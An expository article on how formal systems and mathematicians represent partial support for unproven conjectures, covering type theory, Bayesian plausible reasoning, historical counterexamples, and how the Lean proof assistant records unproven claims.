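# Conjectures as mathematical objects: formal accounts of partial support for unproven claims

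## What a conjecture is and what a formal account must supply

A conjecture is a proposition that someone puts forward as true on evidence that falls short of proof. Mathematicians use conjectures to choose problems, build further theorems on them and argue about how likely they are to be true. Logicians have had a definition of proof for more than a century that is exact enough for a computer to check whether a given text is one, but they have no agreed definition of evidence short of proof. Some proposed systems treat a piece of evidence as a mathematical object in its own right, some attach weights to reasons, some assign probabilities to sentences, and some produce numerical estimates that a new argument can revise. Their designers disagree about basic matters, including whether support for a conjecture is a number.

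### Two examples

In June 1742 the Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler about sums of prime numbers. The claim now called Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, such as 4 = 2 + 2 and 28 = 5 + 23. Euler replied the same month that he regarded it as "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it". It is still unproved, but by 2013 Tomás Oliveira e Silva had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 by distributed computer search and found no exception.

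The other example is the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. It adapts a question that opens the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan's blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). The claim is decidable, which means that a known procedure would settle it if someone ran the procedure to the end. Existing programs that compute the digits of π would eventually print this one, but nobody has the computing resources to run one for long enough.

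As far as anyone knows, checking finitely many cases cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture. Each instance is decidable, since for a given even number one can try all the pairs of smaller primes. But a search through the even numbers stops only if it finds a counterexample, so if the conjecture is true, the search runs forever without confirming it.

The two claims also differ in how much support they have. Most number theorists believe Goldbach's conjecture, but nobody believes that the digit is 7. Yuan gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. The claim about the digit is not a conjecture in the ordinary sense, but we can still give it a definite probability, and 1/10 is a better one than 1/1000.

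### Is being a conjecture a mathematical property?

The entry *conjecture* in nLab, a collaborative wiki on mathematics, defines a conjecture as a proposition that people expect to be true, and so expect to have a proof, although no one currently knows of one. It concludes that being a conjecture is a "sociological aspect of a proposition, not a mathematical aspect". The same proposition becomes a theorem once somebody finds a proof, or its negation becomes a theorem if somebody finds a counterexample.

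Recent events around the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of the primes, fit this description well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the help of the company's model Claude, and he released the argument as computer code that software can check. Two organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, then declared themselves fully confident in the proof, as UA.News reported in *Organizations verify Riemann hypothesis proof using Claude AI*, citing The Guardian. TechRadar, in *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, reported that the proof had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November but advised readers not to count the problem as solved yet. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct,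 according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The standing of the hypothesis changed in those weeks because people's knowledge of the primes changed, although the primes themselves did not.

So the nLab contributors are right that the label is sociological, but it does not follow that support is too. Maynard had reasons for his 98 or 99%, and one can ask whether they justified that figure or only 80%. The answer depends on how the reasons bear on the claim, not on what the profession calls the Riemann hypothesis.

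Ordinary mathematics does have one formal use for conjectures, which the nLab also describes. They can serve as hypotheses. Algebraic geometers have proved many theorems "assuming the standard conjectures", a group of unproven claims in their field. Each such theorem is a fully proved if-then statement. It establishes what would follow from the conjectures, but not whether to believe them.

The statistician Harry Crane, in *Logic of Probability and Conjecture*, wants more than this. He starts with reasoning that any mathematician would accept: somebody conjectures A, has a proof that A implies B, and so conjectures B as well. For example, Goldbach's strong conjecture implies his weak one, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, because one can subtract 3 from the odd number and split the even remainder into two primes. Until Harald Helfgott proved the weak conjecture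 in 2013, anyone who believed the strong one therefore had grounds to believe the weak one. Yet Crane observes that no formal theory justifies the step from conjecturing A to conjecturing B.

He does consider an obvious candidate. Suppose that one conjectures a proposition exactly when its probability reaches some threshold t, a rule that philosophers call the Lockean thesis. A proof that A implies B gives "not A, or B" a probability of 1. The probability of an "or" statement is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so

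1 ≤ Pr(not A) + Pr(B).

Since Pr(A) is at least t, Pr(not A) is at most 1 − t, so Pr(B) is at least t. The inference holds, but it requires a probability function and a threshold that come from outside the mathematics. Crane wants a logic in which truths and conjectures are "mathematical objects of equal standing", so that one can study plausible reasoning inside the system that already contains the proofs. He therefore gives each proposition A a companion, Prob(A), whose members are the pieces of evidence for A.

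### Propositions and judgements

Crane's proposal depends on the distinction between propositions and judgements, which everyday mathematical writing tends to blur. A proposition is something that can be true, such as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". It is the same proposition whether or not anyone believes it. A judgement is an assertion that someone makes about a proposition on some ground, such as "this argument is a proof of it".

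In a formal system, one can negate a proposition, join it to another with "and", or put it after an "if". These operations do not apply to judgements, which stand at the outermost level of an argument and record what has been established. A judgement also depends on a context, the list of assumptions in force. Logicians write the context to the left of a turnstile and the judgement to the right, so Γ ⊢ J means "from the assumptions Γ, one may judge that J".

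Crane turns "A is probable" into a further proposition so that mathematicians can reason about conjectures in the system as well as make them. Offering evidence for A then means making a judgement of the ordinary form about this new proposition. If a conjecture were only a judgement made on weaker grounds than usual, "If A is probable, then B is probable" would not be a statement.

### Propositions as types

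Crane extends the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. In a type theory every object belongs to a type. For example, 3 belongs to the type of natural numbers, written 3 : ℕ. The Curry–Howard correspondence links type theory to logic by relating propositions to types and proofs to programs, as The Indian Express explains in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. A proposition A is a type whose members are its proofs. The judgement a : A then means "a is a proof of A", and a is called a proof term. Proving A means constructing a member of A.

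Each logical connective becomes a way of building new types out of old ones, and the table gives the proof terms for each.

| Type | Reading | What a proof term is |
|---|---|---|
| A × B | A and B | a pair ⟨a, b⟩ of a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A + B | A or B | a proof of A or a proof of B, with a label that shows which |
| A → B | if A, then B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
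| ∏ B(x) | B(x) for every x | a function that returns a proof of B(x) for each x |
| ∑ B(x) | B(x) for some x | a pair of a particular x and a proof of B(x) |
| 0 | contradiction | there is none; 0 is the empty type |
| A → 0, or ¬A | not A | a function that would turn any proof of A into a member of 0 |

The argument from the strong Goldbach conjecture to the weak one shows how an implication can be a function. Let G be the strong conjecture and W the weak one. A proof g of G is a function that takes an even number greater than 2 and returns two primes that sum to it. Given g, we can prove W with a function that takes an odd number n greater than 5, applies g to n − 3 to get primes p and q, and returns the three primes 3, p and q. This recipe for turning g into a proof of W is a term of G → W, and anyone can write it down without having g.

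A short program for g can take an even number, try pairs of primes until one pair sums to it, and return that pair. This works for every input up to 4 × 10^18. A function in type theory, however, must return a value of the promised type for every input, and nobody has shown that the search always finds a pair. The program has never failed in any computation so far, but that evidence does not make it a proof term.

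Negation is less direct in type theory than in school logic. To refute G is to supply a function from proofs of G to the empty type, 0. Suppose somebody found an even number m that is not the sum of two primes. Applying any supposed proof g of G to m would give two primes that sum to m, contradicting the check that no such pair exists. The counterexample therefore yields a term of G → 0. A function from 0 to any type also exists, because it has no inputs to handle. This is the type-theoretic form of the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

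Constructive type theory does not assume excluded middle, the principle that every proposition A is either true or false, written A + ¬A. By the second row of the table, a term of G + ¬G built up by the rules would contain either a proof of Goldbach's conjecture or a refutation, with a label to show which, and nobody has either. Having such terms for all propositions would require a general method that returns a proof or a refutation of any proposition, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists even for arithmetic. One can still add excluded middle as an axiom, as Crane notes, but the resulting term does not show which side holds.

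The system leaves out excluded middle, but it refutes every denial of it. A denial would be a function f from A + ¬A into 0. Any proof of A gives a member of A + ¬A, which f would turn into a contradiction, so f yields a proof of ¬A. That proof also gives a member of A + ¬A, and f turns this into a contradiction too. So ¬¬(A + ¬A) always has a proof, but without excluded middle one cannot in general remove the double negation.

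Without the law of excluded middle, "if A, then B" is also no longer equivalent to "not A, or B", as it is in classical logic. In 2012 anybody could write down the term of G → W given above, but nobody could supply a term of ¬G + W, because that would have required a refutation of the strong conjecture or a proof of the weak one.

Let D be the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. The program that computes this digit and compares it with 7 yields a term of D + ¬D, so here no axiom is needed. A mathematician can have the whole term and still not know whether it contains a proof or a refutation of D, because nobody can run the program.

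### Logical uncertainty and logical omniscience

A person in that position has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. The digit is not random, because the definition of π fixes it, and no theorem supplies the figure of 1/10. Yuan points out that mathematicians have not even proved that π is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run. Such a theorem would still cover only long-run frequencies, not this particular digit.

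Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Yuan mentions 1/ln N as a reasonable guess for the probability that a number N is prime, before one has tried any divisors. For 8,051, this is about one in nine. Someone who notices that the number is odd should roughly double the estimate. Someone who keeps trying divisors will reach 83, find that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and drop the estimate to zero. This person has learned nothing about the outside world and has only thought for longer. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the rules of arithmetic would have had the answer from the start.

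The standard laws of probability build in this idealisation. They require equal probabilities for equivalent statements, and given the axioms of arithmetic every theorem is equivalent to a triviality such as 0 = 0, which has probability 1. Every theorem therefore has probability 1 before anyone has proved it, and the claim about the digit has probability 1 or 0, never 1/10. Each case of Goldbach's conjecture that Oliveira e Silva's search confirmed is also a theorem of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeyed the laws would have been certain of all these cases beforehand and could not have gained any confidence in the conjecture from the search. Most mathematicians would say that the search is evidence, though perhaps not very strong. Several systems that assign probabilities to unproven sentences are attempts to avoid omniscience while keeping as much of the probability calculus as possible.

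### Four questions for any account

Goldbach's conjecture and the digit of π suggest four questions to put to every formal account of support.

1. What kind of object represents support? It could be a credence, that is, a number between 0 and 1 that measures a degree of belief. It could also be a reason with a weight, or a member of a type. Numbers are easy to compare, but 0.9 carries no record of the argument that produced it. An object can keep that record, and then one needs some further means of telling strong evidence from weak.

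2. Where does support come from? An account might explain why 4 × 10^18 successful checks speak for Goldbach's conjecture, or it might only lay down what to do once somebody has declared that they do. The second is a much more modest achievement, though not a worthless one: the rules of deductive logic do not choose anybody's axioms either.

3. How does support combine? Proofs combine freely, since a proof of A and a proof of B always make a pair that proves both. Weaker support need not. Set the threshold for conjecture at 0.9 and consider the ten claims that the distant digit of π is not 0, not 1, and so on up to not 9. Each has a credence of 0.9, so each qualifies as a conjecture, and the ten together are contradictory.

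4. What happens to support when someone refutes the claim? Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a disproof, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof holds up, one can say that the earlier evidence was real but misleading, that it has since lost its force, or that it was never evidence at all. A proof raises no such difficulty, because in a consistent system nobody can refute what someone else has correctly proved.

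## What mathematicians count as evidence for an unproven claim

Much of what mathematicians and philosophers now write about evidence for conjectures goes back to George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) he collected patterns of plausible inference from his own research and from history. His basic pattern is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. As a deduction this is a fallacy. As a rule about credences it is correct, because it follows from Bayes' rule for revising a probability on new information:

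P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B).

Here P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. If A implies B, then P(B|A) is 1, and the rule becomes

P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a mathematician gives A a credence of 0.4 and B a credence of 0.5. A proof of B lifts A to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Had B started at 0.95, A would have risen only to about 0.42. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains the difference by splitting up the denominator:

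P(B) = P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A).

A proven consequence B strongly supports a conjecture A when B would have been surprising if A were false. B therefore supports A more if it had a 1/6 chance of being true without A than if it had an 11/12 chance. Helfgott's proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture added little support for the strong one, which implies it, because hardly any number theorist had doubted the weak one.

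The pattern also requires that B is all one has learned. The philosopher David Corfield's *Bayesianism in Mathematics* gives an example. Let A be the claim that an unknown number is divisible by 4, which implies B, that the number is even. If one then learns that the number is either 2 or 6, B is true but A is false.

Pólya thought one could determine only the direction in which a credence should move, not how far. One of his reasons was a calculation about Neptune, which astronomers had found where Newton's theory of gravitation predicted an unseen planet. Pólya put the prior probability of finding a planet that close to the predicted place at 1/180. If A is Newton's theory and B is the discovery it predicted, P(A)/P(B) cannot exceed 1, so astronomers' prior credence in the theory would have had to be at most 1/180, which is absurd. Corfield recounts that the physicist Edwin Jaynes found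 the mistake. The 1/180 figure assumes only that there is another planet somewhere on the ecliptic, but anyone who already trusted Newton's theory should have given its prediction a high probability too.

### Counting instances

The simplest consequences of a general claim are its instances. Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes, and Gowers asks how likely this would be if the conjecture were false. Someone who knows only that large primes are hard to find might put the probability at one half and be impressed by the check. But an expert would expect some pair of primes to sum to 10,000,000 even if the conjecture were false, because there are so many primes below that number, so the check tells the expert almost nothing about the conjecture.

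It is not obvious how to combine the support from many such checks. One old proposal is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the cases as draws from a bag with an unknown mixture of successes and failures. After m successes and no failures, the probability that the next n draws all succeed is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). Oliveira e Silva's search covered about 2 × 10^18 even numbers, so the rule gives a probability of about 1/2 that the next 2 × 10^18 will also pass. The probability approaches zero as n grows. Corfield points out that if this model were right, no amount of checking could give a claim about infinitely many numbers any positive credence. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz accepted this conclusion about checked cases alone and held that positive credence has to come from knowledge of the subject.

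Some well-known failures suggest that he was at least partly right. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime after checking the five cases from n = 0 to n = 4. The next case, n = 5, gives 4,294,967,297, which equals 641 × 6,700,417. Fermat may have been hasty, but other false conjectures passed far more tests.

In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). Of the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly five do. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the least counterexample, 906,150,257. The more than 900 million consecutive successes before it were weaker support than their number suggests, because they were not independent tests. The lead of the "odd" numbers over the "even" ones changes by exactly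 one each time n increases by one, so a large lead at one n guarantees that the conjecture holds for many of the following values.

Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897 about the numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square greater than 1. He conjectured that, for every n above 1, the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, but nobody has yet found a particular n for which it fails, and computations up to 10^16 have turned up none. A claim can therefore be known to be false even though every instance anyone has examined supports it. Mertens's conjecture also implies the Riemann hypothesis, so by Pólya's pattern, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 1980 would rightly have raised mathematicians' credence in Mertens's conjecture, even though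 it is false.

The third case concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral Li(x), a standard estimate of it. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and Li gives about 78,627. The estimate is too high in every computed table, and many mathematicians believed that it always would be. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the two functions overtake each other infinitely often. By Corfield's figures from 2001, the estimate stays too high at least up to 10^12, and the first reversal appears to come near 1.4 × 10^316. The size of the fluctuations in Littlewood's theorem depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x, which is about 1.2 at 10^12 and only 1.9 at 10^316, so even an enormous table covers very little of the scale that matters for this question.

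Numerical evidence still has value. Gowers notes that these failures are patterns that last a long time and then stop. The 62.8 trillion digits of π that people had computed showed no sign of bias, so for π to favour some digits in the long run, a bias would have to start later. He finds it much harder to imagine a reason for that.

Mathematicians sometimes keep a conjecture even when numerical data seem to count against it. *The Faces of Evidence (in Mathematics)* (Barry Mazur, 2014) describes a computation on about 100 million elliptic curves, which are defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. About 60% had infinitely many rational solutions, and the percentage had been fairly flat over a long range. Specialists still firmly believed that the true proportion was 50%, because conjectures they trusted more implied it.

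### Consequences, special cases, analogies and failed refutations

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Before Alpöge announced his proof, computers had checked the zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10^12, but mathematicians who believed the hypothesis usually gave other reasons as well.

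One piece of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was that, as Peter Sarnak pointed out in 2012, mathematicians had derived a great many results from it and had later proved a significant number of them without it. Another was a proved special case, that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Gowers thinks this is stronger evidence than the figure may suggest, because he would expect the zeros of such a natural function either all to lie on the line or to scatter around it. He finds it hard to conceive of a natural set that lies mostly, but not entirely, on the line.

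Failed attempts to refute a conjecture are stronger evidence when they had a good chance of succeeding. Theory suggests that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis is most likely to be found near the rare places where the zeta function takes unusually large values. Odlyzko therefore searched more promising regions, including 175 million consecutive zeros at a height of around 10^20, and found no exception. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar case for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no quick method of solution. Thousands of problems are known to be "NP-complete", meaning that a quick method for any one of them would give quick methods for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. Thousands of other problems are known to have quick methods. Finding one problem in both groups would refute the conjecture, but nobody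 has found one.

Analogy can be persuasive before anybody knows why it works. In the 18th century Euler noticed that sin x / x behaves in several ways like a polynomial. A polynomial with value 1 at zero is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The roots of sin x / x are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on, which suggested that

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives a coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² for x². In the known series for sin x / x, that coefficient is −1/6. Euler concluded that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, and he checked the sum to several decimal places. The answer is right, but Corfield writes that Euler was still not absolutely confident in it.

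### Four views of what the judgements mean

This section describes what persuades mathematicians. It does not settle what they mean by "probably true" when a claim is already either true or false, or whether the evidence justifies their confidence.

In *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures*, James Franklin (2016) gives the most objective answer, that evidence partially implies a conjecture to a degree determined by logic. The idea comes from John Maynard Keynes. On this view, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis given certain evidence does not depend on anyone's psychology, just as the validity of a proof does not. In *Non-deductive Logic in Mathematics*, Franklin grants that it is hard to see how there could be probabilistic relations between necessary truths, and he defends them partly by working through examples.

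The standard objection is that such degrees require prior probabilities, which logic does not seem to supply. Franklin, in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, replies that priors are imprecise or carry little weight, that one can distinguish reasonable priors from unreasonable ones on logical grounds, and that people who disagree about them usually have different background information. The last point fits the two reactions to 10,000,000 very well. The first is less convincing for conjectures like Li(x) > π(x), where how one judges a long table of values depends almost entirely on one's prior beliefs about large numbers.

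Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, object that it is sometimes irrational to keep an intermediate credence in a claim that one could prove or refute. For example, someone with a calculator can easily check whether 8,051 is prime, so they should not keep a credence of one in nine that it is.

For Corfield, credences belong to mathematicians, who use them to decide what to work on, as Andrew Wiles did when he spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians are not logically omniscient, so the requirement that B be at least as probable as A applies only once they know that A implies B. Defenders of omniscience argue that anyone whose credences fall short of that standard will accept bets that are certain to lose. Corfield replies that people also lose bets about physics or elections to those who know more, and nobody calls that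 irrational.

Corfield's account leaves much to background knowledge, as one of his examples shows. In the 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in the series for a function from complex analysis, is 1 + 196,883. The smallest dimension above 1 in which the monster, a huge group of symmetries, has an irreducible representation is 196,883. Colleagues told him he was talking nonsense. Then the next coefficient, 21,493,760, turned out to be 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876, where the last number is the monster's next dimension. After three or four such sums a connection seemed nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later found one. When Corfield showed the sums to an audience of non-mathematicians, they were not at all convinced. The adding seemed arbitrary to them, but mathematicians know that representations of a group are in general sums of irreducible ones. Bayes' rule is compatible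 with both reactions and does not explain why the mathematicians' was better.

Gowers tries to explain where such probabilities come from. He took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. About 7% of the numbers in that range are prime, so he gave this one a 7% chance before he checked, and it turned out to be prime. He argues that the 7% was still reasonable because he had treated the number as one of many he might have picked in the same arbitrary way. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1/10 for the distant digit of π.

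Goldbach's conjecture does not come from such a procedure, so Gowers changes what the probability is about. He relies on what he calls the no-miracle principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like a miracle has an explanation. Large even numbers are sums of two primes in very many ways, about as many as a random model of the primes predicts. A huge even number with no such sum would be a miracle, so it would need an explanation. "Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true" then means that there is almost certainly no such explanation. Gowers bases that estimate on how often mathematicians have found explanations of the required kind.

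The principle works only for natural statements. Every check of Goldbach's conjecture also agrees with an altered conjecture, that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes but all other even numbers above 2 are. The numbers checked are all far too small to distinguish the two conjectures. This is a mathematical version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why green emeralds do not equally support the claim that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Gowers answers that the altered conjecture could be false without any miracle, because it would fail if the pattern seen so far in the primes continued.

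He suggests that a statement is more natural the fewer arbitrary constants it contains, but what seems natural also depends on what one knows. Put points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, if no three lines meet at a point inside the circle, so the obvious guess for six is 32. But a short argument shows that the count can never exceed n^4, which rules out endless doubling. The natural guess is then the one polynomial of degree four that fits, and it gives 31. Gowers puts the prior probability that an exact formula exists at 3/4, and the chance of getting 31 without one at 1/6. Six points do give 31 regions, which raises the probability of the formula to

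(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4) = 18/19.

Gowers admits that he has no definition of a miracle or of a nice formula that withstands Goodman's puzzle, and he calls the success of the no-miracle principle mysterious. Littlewood's theorem is a useful test of the principle. It does not refute the principle, because there was a reason why Li(x) > π(x) had to fail. The mistake was to estimate that no such reason was likely to exist, and the probability depends on that estimate.

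Mazur offers no theory of the probabilities. He separates whether a result is established, on which mathematicians agree remarkably well, from the more personal evidence that persuades one of them that a direction is promising or a definition important. In his account, a conjecture can also guide research, and in the case of the elliptic curves it led people to discount a large body of data. He describes an analogy between knots and prime numbers in which a theorem about one gives a mathematician a motive to look for a matching theorem about the other. Having a reason to look for a theorem is a lower standard than believing it, and probably closer to how mathematicians use most conjectures from day to day.

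The four views treat disagreement between experts differently. Even after all his computations, Odlyzko remained agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis because the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly. Enrico Bombieri, who knew of those computations, was far less willing to accept that there might be a counterexample. On Franklin's view, either they had different background information or at least one of them had misjudged the evidence. Corfield, following Pólya, can allow that both were reasonable. On Gowers's view, they disagreed about how likely it was that a strange explanation existed. Mazur's approach does not require judging between them, since a field can do well when people pursue different directions.

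### Confirmation by analogy

Many experts thought that the best reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis was an analogy. André Weil had conjectured a similar statement about zeta functions in algebraic geometry, and Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s. Pólya held that an analogy is as strong as one's hope for a common ground from which both claims follow. Nappo and colleagues turn this into a Bayesian argument. Let R be the Riemann hypothesis and W the existence of a proof of Weil's conjecture. Let G be a "bridge" hypothesis, that the pattern of zeros carries over from the geometric setting to the ordinary numbers. Then W raises the probability of R if four conditions hold:

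- P(R|G) > P(R), so the bridge would support the hypothesis.
- P(W|G) > P(W|not G), so the proof supports the bridge.
- P(R|G and W) ≥ P(R|G), so the proof does not count against R if the bridge holds.
- P(R|not G and W) ≥ P(R|not G), so it does not count against R if the bridge fails either.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that G has a credence of 0.5 and that R has a credence of 0.9 if G is true and 0.5 if G is false, or 0.7 overall. Suppose also that W has a probability of 0.8 if G is true and 0.4 if G is false, and that W affects the credence in R only through G. Deligne's proof of W then raises the credence in G to 2/3 and the credence in R to about 0.77.

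The model can also explain why some analogies are weak. If a formula in plane geometry looks like one in solid geometry only because somebody has rearranged the symbols, the resemblance does not support any bridge. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed that, by symmetry, a claim deserves some credence when its analogue is well supported. Nappo and colleagues object that this rule treats superficial and deep resemblances alike.

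The laws of probability don't determine how much credence to give G, just as they don't make the cube, rather than the sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of the square. Some mathematicians reject the analogy between Weil's setting and Riemann's, and if they give G no credence, Deligne's proof does not change their confidence in the Riemann hypothesis. Nappo and colleagues conclude that analogy both passes support from one claim to another, which Bayes' rule can describe, and makes G plausible in the first place, which they doubt any formal rule will capture. They also have to set aside the problem of logical omniscience, because the partial remedies they review, such as treating "A implies B" as an atomic sentence, all have gaps.

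### Checking the judgements against outcomes

If these judgements are reliable, the conjectures that mathematicians trust most should turn out true most often. Most of the existing data do not test this. In 2012 Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied how long conjectures had waited for a proof. They could not rule out the simplest model, in which a conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being proved and so waits a century on average. But they thought their data too incomplete, and the growth in the number of mathematicians too uneven, for firm conclusions. Waiting times also do not measure how confident mathematicians were before the proof.

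Testing the accuracy of mathematicians' credences requires credences recorded before the answer was known. In 2023 Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true, though he said he was speaking very much as a non-expert. If Alpöge's proof stands, the forecast was right, but one success favours a credence of 90% over one of 60% by a factor of only 1.5.

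## How proof assistants record unproven claims

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Its users often encounter unproven claims, and they have three standard ways to write one down. The examples here use Lean, a proof assistant whose logic is a type theory like the one Crane starts from. A small program called the kernel checks that each proof term has the type its author claims. The examples assume that `Goldbach` and `WeakGoldbach` are already defined as the strong and weak forms of Goldbach's conjecture.

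### Hypotheses, axioms and placeholders

The most cautious option is to make the conjecture a hypothesis of a theorem:

```lean
theorem weak_of_strong (h : Goldbach) : WeakGoldbach := …
```

Here `h` stands for an assumed proof of the strong conjecture, and the dots stand for the subtract-3 argument. The assumption is part of the statement, so deriving `WeakGoldbach` from this theorem requires a proof of `Goldbach`. Theorems that assume the standard conjectures, the example in nLab, have the same form. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, `weak_of_strong` is still a correct theorem, but nobody can supply `h`. A refutation would also prove "if Goldbach's conjecture, then B" for every B, so the theorem would then carry no information.

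Repeating a hypothesis in every statement is tedious. One can add the conjecture as an axiom instead:

```lean
axiom goldbach : Goldbach
theorem weak : WeakGoldbach := weak_of_strong goldbach
```

The first line introduces a constant, `goldbach`, that Lean accepts as a proof of the conjecture. The statement of `weak` no longer mentions the assumption, but the command `#print axioms weak` lists every axiom that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems, including `goldbach`. Such lists often include three standard axioms too, which together imply excluded middle, so ordinary mathematics in Lean is classical.

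A false axiom does more damage than a false hypothesis. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual gives an example in which a user adds a contradiction as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a verified counterexample would contradict `goldbach`, and 2 = 5 would follow here too. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, so it would give no warning and would keep accepting `weak` until somebody deleted the axiom.

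The third option is to state the conjecture as a theorem and leave a placeholder for the proof:

```lean
theorem goldbach : Goldbach := by sorry
theorem weak : WeakGoldbach := weak_of_strong goldbach
```

Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, with a warning, and other theorems can build on the result. The placeholder uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a term of any type. If a theorem `weak` relies on it, `#print axioms weak` lists `sorryAx`, which shows that a proof is missing but not which one. If the conjecture turns out to be false, nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof, and users have to rewrite whatever relied on it. A false conjecture adds no further risk of inconsistency, though, because `sorryAx` can already prove any statement.

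None of these options lets a user record a degree of support. Lean gives the same warning for `2 = 5` as for Goldbach's conjecture when `sorry` replaces the proof. If ten theorems each gave a different value for the 10^100th digit of π, from 0 to 9, and each used `sorry`, Lean would treat all ten alike.

### Conjectures in the Equational Theories Project

The mathematician Terence Tao launched a large collaboration in September 2024 that needed a finer record than this. The collaboration studied magmas, as *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A law is an equation that may hold for all elements of a magma, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The commutative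 law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Averaging two numbers, for example, is commutative but not associative, since 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2.

The 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times give 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. By 14 April 2025, more than fifty contributors had settled all of them, and about 37% were true. The contributors formalised 10,657 implications and 586,925 failures of implication in Lean. Programs outside Lean derived the rest, for instance by chaining "A implies B" and "B implies C".

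No general procedure decides whether one law implies another. Every true implication has a finite proof by repeated substitution, which a long enough search would find. But a false implication may fail only in infinite magmas, and somebody has to construct one to refute it. The hardest false implication took several months to refute and formalise, and the Lean proof of its falsity has just over 4,000 lines.

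During this work, contributors often had an argument in a chat thread, or the output of an automated prover, before anyone had a Lean proof. They marked these implications with a special keyword, `conjecture`. Each implication was therefore open, conjectured or proved, and "conjectured" meant that an informal proof existed.

In *terminology of conjecture/proof*, a thread on the project's chat forum, the mathematician Floris van Doorn (2024) objected to the word "conjecture". On day 22 of the project, 362 implications had no Lean proof, but only 132 of these had no proof at all. He wanted to call the others proven but not yet formalised. Tao replied that he read the keyword as "formal conjecture", in contrast to "formal proof", so a statement could be a formal conjecture and still have an informal proof. He added that the project might in theory create formal conjectures on weaker grounds,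 such as a probabilistic heuristic that its members strongly believed to be accurate but could not prove.

Tao withdrew that remark two hours later, after another participant asked how the label distinguished a counterexample that an automated prover had found from a guess. He answered that the label was meant to direct people's effort, so a claim should have it only if there was a practical route to a Lean proof. An informal proof offers such a route, but a heuristic argument probably does not.

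Mario Carneiro, another participant, replied that a claim with no such route was exactly what he would call a conjecture, and gave the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as an example. His use of the word is the ordinary one. Tao departed from it because nearly everyone expected all the outstanding implications to be false, so marking them as conjecturally false would not have helped anyone choose which to work on. If people had expected about half to be true, he wrote, it might have made sense to have three categories, "conjectured", "informally proven" and "formally proven". Contributors could then have used the first to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

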